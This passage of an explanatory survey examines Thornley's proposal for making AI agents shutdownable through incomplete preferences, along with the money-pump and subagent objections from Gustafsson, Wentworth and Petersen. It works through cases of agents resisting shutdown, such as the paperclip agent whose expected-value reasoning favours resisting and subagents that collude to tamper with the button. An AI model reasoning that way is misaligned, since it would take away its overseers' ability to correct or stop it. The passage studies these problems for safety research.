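If an agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, Negative Dominance requires that it also prefer some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y. When X and Y have no trajectory lengths in common, POST rules out any such preference between trajectories, so the agent can't prefer either lottery to the other.

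Part-shared-length lotteries are harder. Suppose the money-making agent can choose either $3 and a life of length 1 for certain, or a lottery with a two-thirds chance of $2 at length 1 and a one-third chance of $5 at length 2. The certain $3 has a two-thirds chance of giving the agent a trajectory it prefers to the lottery's outcome, and no chance of giving it one it disprefers. Thornley shows that an agent that always preferred an option for this reason would have cyclic preferences.

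The argument uses two conditions:

- **Acyclicity:** the agent's preferences never run in a circle.
- **Non-Arbitrariness:** if the agent has any preference between part-shared-length lotteries, it has one in the clearest cases. More exactly, there is some ε > 0 such that the agent prefers one option to another whenever it prefers the first option's trajectory in states of the world with a total probability of at least 1 − ε, and never disprefers it.

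The next table shows what each of six options yields in three equally likely states of the world. For example, "$5, length 2" means a trajectory of length 2 that earns $5.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
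| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Suppose that preferring the outcome in two states out of three is enough for the agent to prefer one lottery to another. The agent then prefers A to B, because A earns more at the same length in states 1 and 2, and the agent has no preference in state 3, where the lengths differ. It prefers B to C because of states 1 and 3, and it likewise prefers C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A. This cycle violates Acyclicity. If two states out of three are not enough, a longer table with more states produces the same kind of cycle. So the agent can't have preferences between part-shared-length lotteries.

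Non-Arbitrariness is the least obvious of these conditions, since an agent might have a few isolated preferences between part-shared-length lotteries without following any general rule. But the proof of Neutrality doesn't use it. The proof requires only that the agent have no preference between different-length lotteries, which follows from POST and Negative Dominance.

### Why the agent does not choose at random whether to resist

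If the agent had no preference between resisting and allowing shutdown, it would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that a competent agent will treat these options as same-length lotteries, so it can prefer one to the other.

For example, the agent may believe that if it allows shutdown, it will shut down at timestep 1 with probability 0.99 and at timestep 2 with probability 0.01, and that resisting reverses these probabilities. Both times remain possible whatever it does, so the two lotteries are same-length.

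Thornley argues that a competent agent will never give a possible lifespan positive probability after one action and zero probability after another. If the agent updates its beliefs by conditioning on evidence, it can never raise a probability from zero. If it took the second action and then heard God announce that it would have the lifespan it had ruled out, it would still be certain that the announcement was false. It might even accept a bet that loses everything if the announcement is true and wins nothing otherwise.

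Lengths that the agent has already outlived are harmless exceptions, because they have zero probability whatever it does next. The agent can give every other possible length a positive probability, even if there are infinitely many, because timesteps come one after another and it can assign 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This wouldn't work for the exact points where a dart might land, because there are too many of them.

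A competent agent may not need to avoid zero probabilities altogether. A real system might round very small probabilities to zero and still do well at nearly everything. Suppose such a system concludes that resisting shutdown will certainly give it a life of length 2, while allowing shutdown could give it a life of length 1 or 2. These options are part-shared-length lotteries, so by POSL the system has no preference between them and will sometimes resist.

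If the system had assigned a one-in-a-billion chance to resistance failing, then by Thornley's later results it would have allowed shutdown every time, provided that resisting had some downside for it. So a tiny rounding error could determine whether an agent ever resists. Developers would need to check how an agent handles very small probabilities, and they could keep several independent off-switches so that the agent is seldom certain resistance will work.

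### Paying to change the odds

Suppose an ice cream shop gives a customer a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. The customer has no preference between any two flavours on the wheel. He can pay the server a dollar to make one flavour more likely, but the server can't rule any out. Thornley thinks the customer will keep the dollar, whether the lack of preference is indifference or a preferential gap.

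He generalizes this as a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Let X be a lottery p₁X₁ + … + pₙXₙ and let Y be a lottery q₁Y₁ + … + qₙYₙ, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. ILPACS requires the agent to prefer X to Y if:

- the agent has no preference between any two of X₁, …, Xₙ, and
- the agent weakly prefers each Xᵢ to the matching Yᵢ, and strictly prefers at least one.

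In the shop, each Xᵢ is a free flavour and each Yᵢ is the same flavour, but it costs the customer a dollar. The server can change the probabilities, but he can't offer any result better than one the customer already had a chance of getting.

Thornley gives two reasons to expect ILPACS from competent agents. Suppose that on Mondays a customer can choose a flavour or spin a wheel that picks one. On Tuesdays the customer has to use the wheel but can bribe the server. Someone who is willing to spin on Monday and bribe on Tuesday behaves strangely, because if they care which flavour they get, they could have chosen it themselves on Monday.

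The other reason comes from training. A user won't mind if a coffee-fetching agent picks at random between two identical cups. But training will discourage the agent from spending the user's money to bribe the barista for the right-hand cup, because that wastes money on something the user doesn't care about.

However, an agent can have preferential gaps without satisfying ILPACS. The customer who scores flavours for richness and freshness gave pistachio (3, 1) and mint (1, 2), and had no preference between them. Suppose this customer judges a gamble by its average on each score. Suppose also that the wheel gives the two flavours equal chances, and that a bribe raises the chance of pistachio to 0.9 but its cost takes 0.1 off both scores.

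- Without the bribe, the averages are 2 for richness and 1.5 for freshness.
- With the bribe, they are 2.7 for richness and 1 for freshness.

Neither option is better on both scores, so the customer has no preference and will sometimes pay the bribe. This way of choosing is consistent and even satisfies Independence, which Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents violate. Thornley would still find the customer's behaviour odd, but his argument from training is stronger than an appeal to oddness. It suggests that developers can discourage this kind of waste, and should check whether they have succeeded instead of assuming that any competent agent will satisfy ILPACS.

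### Neutrality

Neutrality is the condition that the agent never makes a sacrifice to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. It applies to two same-length lotteries, X and Y, by comparing what they give at each possible length, regardless of how likely that length is. If the agent weakly prefers what X gives at every possible length, and strictly prefers it at one or more, it must always choose X over Y.

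To prove this, Thornley splits each lottery by length. X₁ is what X gives if the trajectory turns out to have the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gives at the next shortest, and so on. Y₁, Y₂ and the rest are the matching parts of Y. The agent has no preference between X₁ and X₂, or between any other two parts of X, because they have different lengths. It weakly prefers each part of X to the matching part of Y and strictly prefers at least one. By ILPACS, it therefore prefers X to Y. (If only one length is possible, there is nothing to prove.)

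Thornley reports that Sami Petersen has derived Neutrality in another way, from POST and a condition called Comparability Class Dominance. This condition groups trajectories that have no preferential gap between them. Roughly, it requires an agent to prefer X to Y if X is at least as good within every group and better within one. If an agent has gaps only between trajectories of different lengths, each group consists of all the trajectories of one length, so the condition is already close to Neutrality.

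#### The paperclip agent

Suppose that developers train an agent to be neutral but fail to give it the goals they wanted, so it cares only about making paperclips. It knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting would cost it one paperclip at the first timestep but make a longer life much more likely. Thornley gives these numbers:

| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes at timestep 2 | Paperclips if shutdown comes at timestep 3 | Expected total |
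|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares allowing and resisting shutdown separately for each time at which shutdown could come. If shutdown comes at timestep 2, allowing it gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If shutdown comes at timestep 3, allowing it gives three and resisting gives two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the neutral agent always allows it, even though it has the wrong goal.

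This can look like the mistake of ignoring how a choice changes the probabilities of its outcomes. Thornley describes a case from the philosopher James M. Joyce in which a shady character offers to protect a driver's car for $10. Whether the driver returns to an intact windshield or a smashed one, he will wish he had kept the money. But he should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

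The comparison fails because the driver would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the $10 and have a smashed one. The paperclip agent has no preference between ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ and ⟨1, shutdown⟩, which have different lengths. Its choice depends on this lack of preference, so if training left it with even a slight preference for later shutdown, it would have a reason to resist shutdown.

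### Why the agent will not resist when resisting costs something

Thornley generalizes the paperclip case with a condition called Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC). It holds in a situation if, for each way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that satisfies three requirements:

- the two options are same-length lotteries,
- the agent weakly prefers allowing shutdown at every possible length, and
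- it strictly prefers allowing shutdown at one or more lengths.

Neutrality describes choices between two options, but a real agent usually has more. Thornley therefore adds Maximality, which requires an agent to reject any option if it prefers another available one, and to choose at random among the rest.

If ReSIC holds, then for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that a neutral agent prefers. By Maximality, the agent therefore never resists, whatever other options it has.

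ReSIC should hold very often, because resisting shutdown uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goal. For example, the paperclip agent could spend an hour copying itself to another server or making a paperclip. If it makes the paperclip, it has one more no matter when it is shut down. Thornley thinks that ReSIC holds in almost all situations and discusses exceptions, including some where the agent resists by accident.

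For the same reason, a neutral agent won't try to cause its own shutdown if doing so takes resources it could use for its goal. This satisfies another of Soares and colleagues' demands, and operators don't have to keep the button out of the agent's reach, as they must with an agent that wants to be shut down. Their demand about successors is harder to meet. Thornley concedes that POST alone gives no guarantee about the sub-agents an agent might create.

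ReSIC fails in the shutdown-influencing states of the First Theorem, because no action there is better than another at any trajectory length. A neutral agent won't tamper with the button if tampering makes things worse at some length and better at none. This holds however small the loss is and however much longer the agent could have kept running, so a patient neutral agent is no more willing than an impatient one to make sacrifices just to avoid shutdown.

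### Long-term investment and a common scale

Neutrality alone does not guide an agent's choices enough to make it useful. Thornley gives the example of an agent that, between trajectories of the same length, prefers the one that leaves more money in the user's bank account. The agent can make $1 now, or invest and get $3 at the second timestep if it is still running. Whatever it does, there is a 0.01 chance that it is shut down before the investment pays out.

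| Action | Early shutdown (probability 0.01) | Later shutdown (probability 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | ⟨1, shutdown⟩ | ⟨1, 0, shutdown⟩ |
| Invest | ⟨0, shutdown⟩ | ⟨0, 3, shutdown⟩ |

Exploit is better if shutdown comes early, and Invest is better if it comes later. Neutrality applies only when one option is at least as good as the other at every possible shutdown time, so it allows the agent to invest here but doesn't ensure that it will.

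Thornley solves this by comparing how much is at stake at each length. He assumes that, among lotteries of any single length, the agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory, including Completeness. This is consistent with POST, which allows gaps in preference only between different lengths. The agent therefore has a utility function u₁ for length 1, another, u₂, for length 2, and so on.

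At this stage, it makes no sense to add u₁ to u₂, because they have no common unit. To give them one, Thornley uses a rule inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which he calls the Ramsey Yardstick. Let X_l and Y_l be lotteries of length l, and let X_m and Y_m be lotteries of length m. The rule is that

u_l(X_l) − u_l(Y_l) = u_m(X_m) − u_m(Y_m)

exactly when the agent is indifferent between ½X_l + ½Y_m and ½Y_l + ½X_m. In other words, two gains at different lengths are the same size if the agent would just as soon have an even chance of one as of the other.

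For example, suppose that developers want an extra dollar to count equally at lengths 1 and 2. They train the agent to be indifferent between these lotteries:

- **Early:** ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.5, and ⟨0, 0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.5.
- **Late:** ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.5, and ⟨0, 1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.5.

Early gives the extra dollar if the life is short, and Late gives it if the life is long. Training the agent to choose randomly between them is not enough, because the agent might have a preferential gap instead of being indifferent. Developers also have to train it to choose Early every time if they raise Early's first prize from $1 to $2, and to choose the better lottery every time after any other improvement or worsening of either one.

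Thornley proves that a single indifference of this kind fixes the scale for all other lotteries of the two lengths. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Early and Late, and values $3 three times as much as $1 at both lengths. Then, at each length, a one-quarter chance of $3 has the same expected utility as a three-quarter chance of $1. Substituting these equivalent gambles into Early and Late shows that the agent is also indifferent between versions that offer $3 in place of $1. His proof in the other direction, from indifference to equal differences in utility, uses Neutrality, although his statement of the theorem does not list it as an assumption.

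### Neutrality+

With a common scale in place, Thornley can state Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies it chooses X over Y every time if they are same-length lotteries and

Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where Xᵢ is what X gives at length i, and the sum covers every possible length. The probability of each length doesn't appear in the formula. In the investment example, Exploit is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The paperclip agent still allows shutdown, by 1 + 3 = 4 to 0 + 2 = 2.

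The proof needs Neutrality, Transitivity and a third condition discussed below. It works by finding intermediate lotteries that connect X to Y. With Invest and Exploit, there are three steps:

1. Replace Invest with an even chance of ⟨0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 2.5, shutdown⟩. This is no better at length 1 and worse at length 2, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest.
2. Move one dollar from the long trajectory to the short one, which gives an even chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 1.5, shutdown⟩. By the Ramsey Yardstick, the agent is indifferent to this change.
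3. Compare the result with Exploit. It is equal at length 1 and better at length 2, by 1.5 to 1, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Exploit.

By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit. The general proof uses as many of these transfers as necessary. This always works because the total utility at the start is larger than Y's total.

The proof covers lotteries with finitely many possible lengths. If there is no longest length and an agent gives every length some probability, the sum has infinitely many terms. Thornley suggests handling this case by choosing the scales carefully. For example, developers could keep the sum finite by making very long lives count for less and less.

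#### A condition that needs narrowing

When there are more than two possible lengths, each transfer changes only part of a lottery, so Thornley needs a condition that keeps the agent indifferent when the rest is added back. He calls it Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, also his name for a related condition in the First Theorem. For any lotteries X and Y that give each length the same probability, the agent must be indifferent between X and Y if and only if it is indifferent between them when each is mixed with the same third lottery Z in the same proportion.

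In the first version of the 2025 paper, Z can be any lottery, which is too broad. For example, the agent could be indifferent between Early and Late, and Z could be ⟨0, shutdown⟩ for certain, mixed half and half with each of them separately.

- Early mixed with Z has an average utility of 1/3 at length 1, because the chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ is now 0.25 out of 0.75. At length 2 it has 0, so the total is 1/3.
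- Late mixed with Z has 0 at length 1. At length 2 it still has 1, because Z contains no trajectories of that length, so the total is 1.

Neutrality+ therefore requires the agent to prefer the mixture with Late, while Thornley's condition requires it to be indifferent. No agent can do both, so the proof's assumptions, as he first stated them, contradict each other.

The problem can easily be fixed by applying the condition only when Z has no lengths in common with X and Y, or gives each length the same probability as they do. Thornley's proofs use the condition only in these cases, and an agent that ranks same-length lotteries by the sum above satisfies this narrower version. ILPACS must similarly be restricted to lotteries whose parts have different lengths, but the proof of Neutrality uses it only for those. Neutrality and Neutrality+ therefore still follow from the restricted conditions.

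#### How the scales replace probabilities

Thornley describes the resulting agent as behaving like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't change its chance of shutdown at each moment. The agent can still have accurate beliefs, including that resisting would make later shutdown more likely, but it gives this no weight. He sees this as an advantage over plans to give an agent a false belief that shutdown is impossible, since that agent might discover the truth or adopt other false beliefs to fit the first.

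The scales determine which fixed probabilities the agent appears to assume. Suppose the investment pays $1.50 instead of $3. If a dollar counts equally at both lengths, the agent prefers Exploit by 2 to 1.5, as if early shutdown were as likely as later shutdown. But early shutdown has a probability of only 0.01, so the user would expect about $1.49 from Invest and $1 from Exploit. Developers could avoid this mistake by making a dollar at length 2 count 99 times as much as a dollar at length 1. Exploit would then be worth 1 + 99 = 100 and Invest 0 + 148.5 = 148.5.

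Thornley compares his agent favourably with Armstrong's and Holtman's, which act as if shutdown will never come and so make long investments even when they are very unlikely to last long enough to benefit. A neutral agent's scales can give early shutdown some weight, but they don't change with the evidence. If the chance of early shutdown rose to 0.99 after training, the agent with the 99-to-1 scales would still invest, although the user would now expect less than two cents from the investment. The agent ignores information about its chances of survival whether or not it could have influenced them, so developers would need to estimate those chances well in advance or retrain the agent when they change.

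#### Complete preferences in deployment

An agent that satisfies POST has incomplete preferences over all lotteries, but Neutrality+ makes its preferences complete over same-length lotteries. If competent agents only ever choose between same-length lotteries, as Thornley argues, then the deployed agent will never face a choice that involves a preferential gap. The gaps matter in training, when developers present the agent with choices between trajectories of different lengths and train it to have no preference. The agent later ignores the probabilities of those lengths when it chooses between same-length lotteries.

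Completeness doesn't recreate the problem from the Second Theorem, because this agent has a different standard for what counts as an improvement. It prefers one same-length lottery to another when the first gives a better result at some length and worse results at other lengths don't outweigh it. Making a long life more likely doesn't count as an improvement. The agent can therefore rank every option it meets without gaining a reason to delay shutdown for its own sake. Its behaviour still depends on training having left the gaps in its preferences, and on the agent not closing them later to avoid losing out in a series of trades.

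## Whether a competent agent can keep incomplete preferences

Thornley's plan works only while the agent keeps its preferential gaps. If growing competence led the agent to fill them, its preferences would be complete, and his theorems would again imply that it has reasons to interfere with its shutdown button.

People usually expect agents to fill gaps in their preferences because the gaps can make them lose out in trades. A money pump is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it worse off than it needed to be, like the academic's circle of contract trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* also contains money pumps against agents with incomplete preferences.

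### A money pump with three options

The simplest of these needs only the ice cream customer. He prefers mint with chips to plain mint, and has no preference between pistachio and either of them. He is holding a mint with chips when a seller makes him two offers:

1. He can swap the mint with chips for pistachio. If he refuses, the trading ends.
2. If he accepted, he can now swap the pistachio for plain mint.

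The customer has no preference in either choice, so he may accept both offers and end up with plain mint, although he could have kept the chips. A customer who was indifferent between pistachio and mint with chips would refuse the second offer, because by Transitivity he would prefer pistachio to plain mint.

Whether the customer loses depends on how he chooses when he has no preference. If he tosses a fair coin each time, he ends up with plain mint a quarter of the time. If he keeps what he has unless he prefers what is on offer, he refuses the first swap and loses nothing. But this second rule fails if he starts with plain mint and can swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for mint with chips. He refuses the first swap and misses a sure improvement.

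The academic's preferences made his loss certain because he preferred each new contract to the one he held, whereas the ice cream customer's preferences only permit a loss. The customer could follow his preferences and do well, so it is harder to blame them if he loses. Still, such preferences are dangerous for an agent that chooses at random when it lacks a preference, as it does on Thornley's definition. If twenty coin-tossing customers met the seller, the chance that none of them lost would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. An agent with incomplete preferences therefore needs a rule that excludes the losing series of trades.

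### Making the loss certain

Gustafsson argues that the customer's mistake is the first swap. Once he holds the pistachio, the mint with chips is gone, and only his preferences between the remaining options should guide him, a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. It implies that swapping pistachio for plain mint is not irrational at that point, so the customer should avoid getting there. Accepting the first offer might leave him with something worse than mint with chips and can't get him anything he prefers to it.

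This precaution protects him from the first pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build a second one in which the loss is certain. The customer again starts with mint with chips. The seller makes up to four offers, and the trading ends as soon as he accepts one:

1. Keep the mint with chips and pay $1.
2. Keep the mint with chips and pay $2.
3. Take pistachio for free.
4. Take pistachio and pay $1.

If he refuses all four, he keeps the mint with chips for free. Suppose that none of these payments is large enough to create a preference between the two flavours. The customer can then work backwards:

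- At the fourth offer, he has no preference, so he might pay $1 for pistachio.
- At the third, refusing might therefore cost him $1 for the same pistachio, and can't get him anything he prefers to free pistachio. As a precaution, he would accept.
- At the second, he is in effect choosing between paying $2 for the mint with chips and getting free pistachio. He has no preference, so he might pay.
- At the first, refusing might lead him to pay $2 instead of $1, and can't get him anything he prefers to paying $1. He accepts, and pays a dollar for the ice cream he was already holding.

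The customer could have refused all four offers without ever acting against a preference. He doesn't because he can't count on himself to refuse the fourth. Being sure that he will refuse it doesn't help, because Gustafsson's argument for the precaution doesn't depend on what the customer believes he will do later.

### Keeping to a plan

Resolute choice gives up Decision-Tree Separability. A resolute agent makes a plan and keeps to it, even where choosing afresh would permit something else. In the first pump, the resolute customer compares three plans: keep the mint with chips, swap once, or swap twice. He rejects swapping twice because it would leave him with plain mint, which is worse than the mint with chips he started with. If he then plans to swap once, he refuses the plain mint when the seller offers it.

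Resolute choice can require an agent to choose one option when, at the time of acting, it prefers another. It doesn't here, because the customer has no preference between the pistachio and the plain mint. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice later in the book. But even if keeping to the plan is not rational, a capable agent might still do it, and a designer might be able to train an agent to.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley stresses that money-pump arguments are usually meant to show that agents are rationally required to satisfy some condition, whereas people in AI safety often use them to predict that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy it. People in the field also appeal to "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent must act as an expected utility maximiser or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if the agent prefers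 another available strategy. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. Some theorems derive expected utility from conditions like Completeness, but the case for those conditions comes from money pumps, which need further assumptions that might be false. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility.

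Thornley's counterexample is an agent that never chooses an option worse than one it has turned down. It can trade mint with chips for pistachio, but will then refuse to trade the pistachio for plain mint, because plain mint is worse than the mint with chips it gave up.

### Agents that fill their own gaps

Even if an agent can avoid money pumps, it might still have a reason to complete its preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that it does, with Thornley's proposal in mind. Wentworth previously thought that incomplete preferences need not make an agent do worse, and he credits Soares with changing his mind.

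In their example, an agent consists of two subagents, John and David, who share a pizza. It accepts a trade only if both prefer the new topping. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with each, so the agent they form has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that each could give up his veto if the other does the same. The agent could then swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, with a net shift from mushroom to pepperoni.

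This deal may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose that on half of all evenings, they start with mushroom and have a 0.2 chance of being offered anchovy. On the other half, they start with anchovy and have a 0.6 chance of being offered pepperoni. If both drop their vetoes, they lose anchovy more often than they gain it, and David's average utility falls from 2 to 1.9.

They can fix this by randomizing. John always gives up his veto, while David gives up his with probability 1/3. The chance of gaining anchovy is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the chance of losing it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.1.

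| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Randomized deal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any agent with what they call strongly incomplete preferences, meaning that it prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. The agent moves from A to C with one probability and from C to B with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common, so some pair of probabilities leaves C as common as before. The agent then gets B more often and A less often. Wentworth and Lorell also show that preferences without this pattern can be represented by a utility function. They conclude that an agent has an incentive to commit or modify itself until it has a utility function.

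An agent that satisfies POST has strongly incomplete preferences, so the argument would apply to it.

Wentworth and Lorell call this argument informal and list several gaps in it. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely, and the necessary offers must have some chance of coming. Commenters add that contracts may take effort to make, and that bargaining can fail when each side has private information. One commenter describes a case where the randomized deal still misses a sure gain two times in three. Wentworth replies that the argument requires only that some improvement exist, since an agent could then look for a better one.

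### Planning ahead instead of making a contract

John and David look ahead when they make their contract but not when they trade. In the comments on the post, Thornley objects that the agent wouldn't need the contract if it planned its trades. He proposes the Caprice Rule. An agent following it rejects a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If this agent can see that mushroom will lead to anchovy and then to pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom.

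He raises a dilemma against the contract argument. If an agent foresees the trades, it can avoid a dominated series without completing its preferences. If it doesn't foresee them, it never learns what it missed, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change.

Wentworth replies that an agent can think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley extends the rule to cover this case. Suppose that after swapping mushroom for anchovy, the agent has a one-in-four chance of being offered pepperoni, which it would accept. Swapping is worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 to David and 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 to John. Keeping the mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. Neither choice is better for both David and John, so neither is dominated.

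However, an agent that plans before it knows which pizza it will start with can do even better by adopting the terms of the randomized deal as its plan. It then needs no contract, but it has decided in advance how to choose across its gaps. Wentworth suspects that the Caprice Rule completes an agent's preferences in this way, one decision at a time. Thornley accepts that the rule moves them towards completeness, but says they might take a very long time to become complete, or never do so. He also concedes that the agent may be indifferent to completing them. If so, it has no reason to fill its gaps or to protect them, and a small outside incentive could determine which it does.

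### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that an agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated plans in a wide range of situations. He represents each situation as a finite decision tree. The agent chooses at some points in the tree, chance determines what happens at others, and each branch ends in an outcome.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The ice cream customer may be unexploitable without being opportunistic.

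The agent's preferences need only avoid cycles of weak preference that contain a strict preference, so they can be incomplete and even intransitive. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a rule called Strong Maximality to always leave the agent at least one option. The rule rejects every option that the agent ranks below another, and then any option that the agent considers exactly as good as a rejected one.

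Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), permits a plan if:

- it passes Strong Maximality among the plans still available, and
- no other plan that also passes was better than it at an earlier point.

At the seller's second offer, pistachio and plain mint both meet the first condition. Plain mint fails the second, because the plan of ending up with it was worse than keeping the mint with chips. DSM only decides between options that the agent has no preference between, so it never requires the agent to act against a preference.

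Petersen proves results for different ways of planning:

- An agent that doesn't look ahead at all can still avoid being forced into a sure loss, if chance plays no part.
- An agent that looks ahead and follows whichever plan DSM permits, reconsidering as it goes, reaches only outcomes that were acceptable at the start. With chance events, this holds if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
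- An agent that works backwards from its predicted later choices gets the same guarantee even when the probabilities do depend on its plans. Strong Maximality alone would not be enough for this agent.

A resolute agent also avoids dominated plans, since it never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

All the results after the first require the agent to know the tree or assign probabilities to the ways it might continue. If the agent gets an offer it never considered, it may regret an earlier choice, but Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences can have the same bad luck.

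These theorems answer the claim that gaps must lead to dominated strategies. They don't show that an agent will keep its gaps, because the general results assume that its preferences stay the same throughout the decision tree.

Petersen's results also don't cover neutral agents when chance is involved. His agent ranks one plan above another only if the plan is at least as good, on average, according to every utility function in a set. In Thornley's paperclip example, some of these functions could favour later shutdown so strongly that they rank resisting shutdown above allowing it. Petersen's agent would then have no preference between the two, but a neutral agent prefers to allow shutdown. Neutral agents violate Independence, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that Independence conflicts with Negative Dominance when an agent has preferential gaps over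 a rich enough set of outcomes. Thornley relies on Negative Dominance in his own results, so it would take a separate proof to show that neutral agents avoid dominated plans. Petersen leaves applying his results to Thornley's proposal for later work.

### Trammelling

After turning down mint with chips, Petersen's customer always chooses pistachio over plain mint, as he would if he preferred pistachio. The worry about trammelling is that, over many choices like this, an agent that avoids dominated plans will end up acting as if its preferences were complete.

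In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows the tree or has probabilities for it. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will go, but it could equally well have walked towards the water. Similarly, the customer could have planned from the start to end up with either pistachio or mint with chips. He would never have chosen plain mint, because he prefers mint with chips. This part of the case is a conceptual argument with no formal proof.

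Petersen proves limits on trammelling for agents that meet choices they never considered. Suppose the customer thinks he is making a single choice and takes the pistachio, but the seller then offers him plain mint. He has to refuse the mint if he is never to settle for less than he knew he could have had, so he is trammelled. Such trammelling can happen only if the new choices bring new outcomes.

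Petersen sorts outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and none in different classes. He proves that the agent can always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. The proof covers decision trees without chance events and assumes that preferences are transitive. If the agent can compare two trajectories exactly when they have the same length, each length is a class, so the agent could still choose freely among the best trajectories of each length, however many choices it had made.

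### Permitted plans and actual behaviour

Wentworth thinks these results address the wrong question. As he understands DSM, the agent picks one of the permitted plans at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If one permitted plan ends with the button pressed and another ends with it unpressed, the agent might pick the second and actively stop its operators from pressing the button, even though it could have picked the first.

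Petersen agrees that having several permitted plans is not enough to make an agent shutdownable. He thinks they matter because they reveal a gap in the agent's preferences. If the agent has no preference between two trajectories, it has no preference about which one becomes more likely, and Thornley's other conditions then give it a reason not to sacrifice anything to change their probabilities.

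He also denies that the agent acts as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it picks pistachio when it could have had mint with chips. An observer who inferred that it was indifferent would expect it always to choose an improved pistachio over mint with chips, but it doesn't always do so. Another commenter answers that if complete preferences could have produced any given series of choices, a designer might as well build an agent that has them. But complete preferences that fit one series would lead to wrong predictions about others, and operators need to know what the agent will do in new situations.

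Wentworth restates his question in terms of the preferences an agent's behaviour reveals. A shutdownable agent should refuse to spend resources on influencing whether the button is pressed, but should still spend them to improve what happens in each case. He worries that an agent with gaps in its preferences will act like two subagents, one favouring a press and the other favouring no press, that make a deal with each other.

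For example, an agent might face two equally likely situations, each with a 0.5 chance that the button is pressed if the agent leaves it alone. In the first, the agent's life is worth 3 if the button is pressed and 1 if it isn't. In the second, these values are reversed. The agent could give up 0.1 of this value to raise the chance of a press to 0.9 in the first situation, and the same amount to lower it to 0.1 in the second.

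| Plan | Overall chance of a press | Average value if pressed | Average value if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Make the deal | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Both subagents gain from the deal. If a press means a short life and no press means a long one, a neutral agent that compared the two plans in advance would also gain, because the deal gives a better result at either length. This is a form of managing the news.

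If the agent decided only after learning which situation it was in, it would leave the button alone. In the first situation, interfering lowers the value at both lengths, from 3 to 2.9 if the button is pressed and from 1 to 0.9 if it isn't. The deal therefore appeals only to an agent that plans in advance and keeps to its plan. Resolute choice protects an agent with gaps from money pumps, but here it would lead the agent to tamper with its button.

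Petersen replies that his results don't depend on subagents, and that they rule out any commitment that would predictably make the agent better off by its own preferences. But he accepts that collusion looks like the main initial obstacle to building an agent with incomplete preferences out of subagents. His reply also leaves the question open for neutral agents, because his theorems don't cover them when chance is involved.

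### Pressure from training

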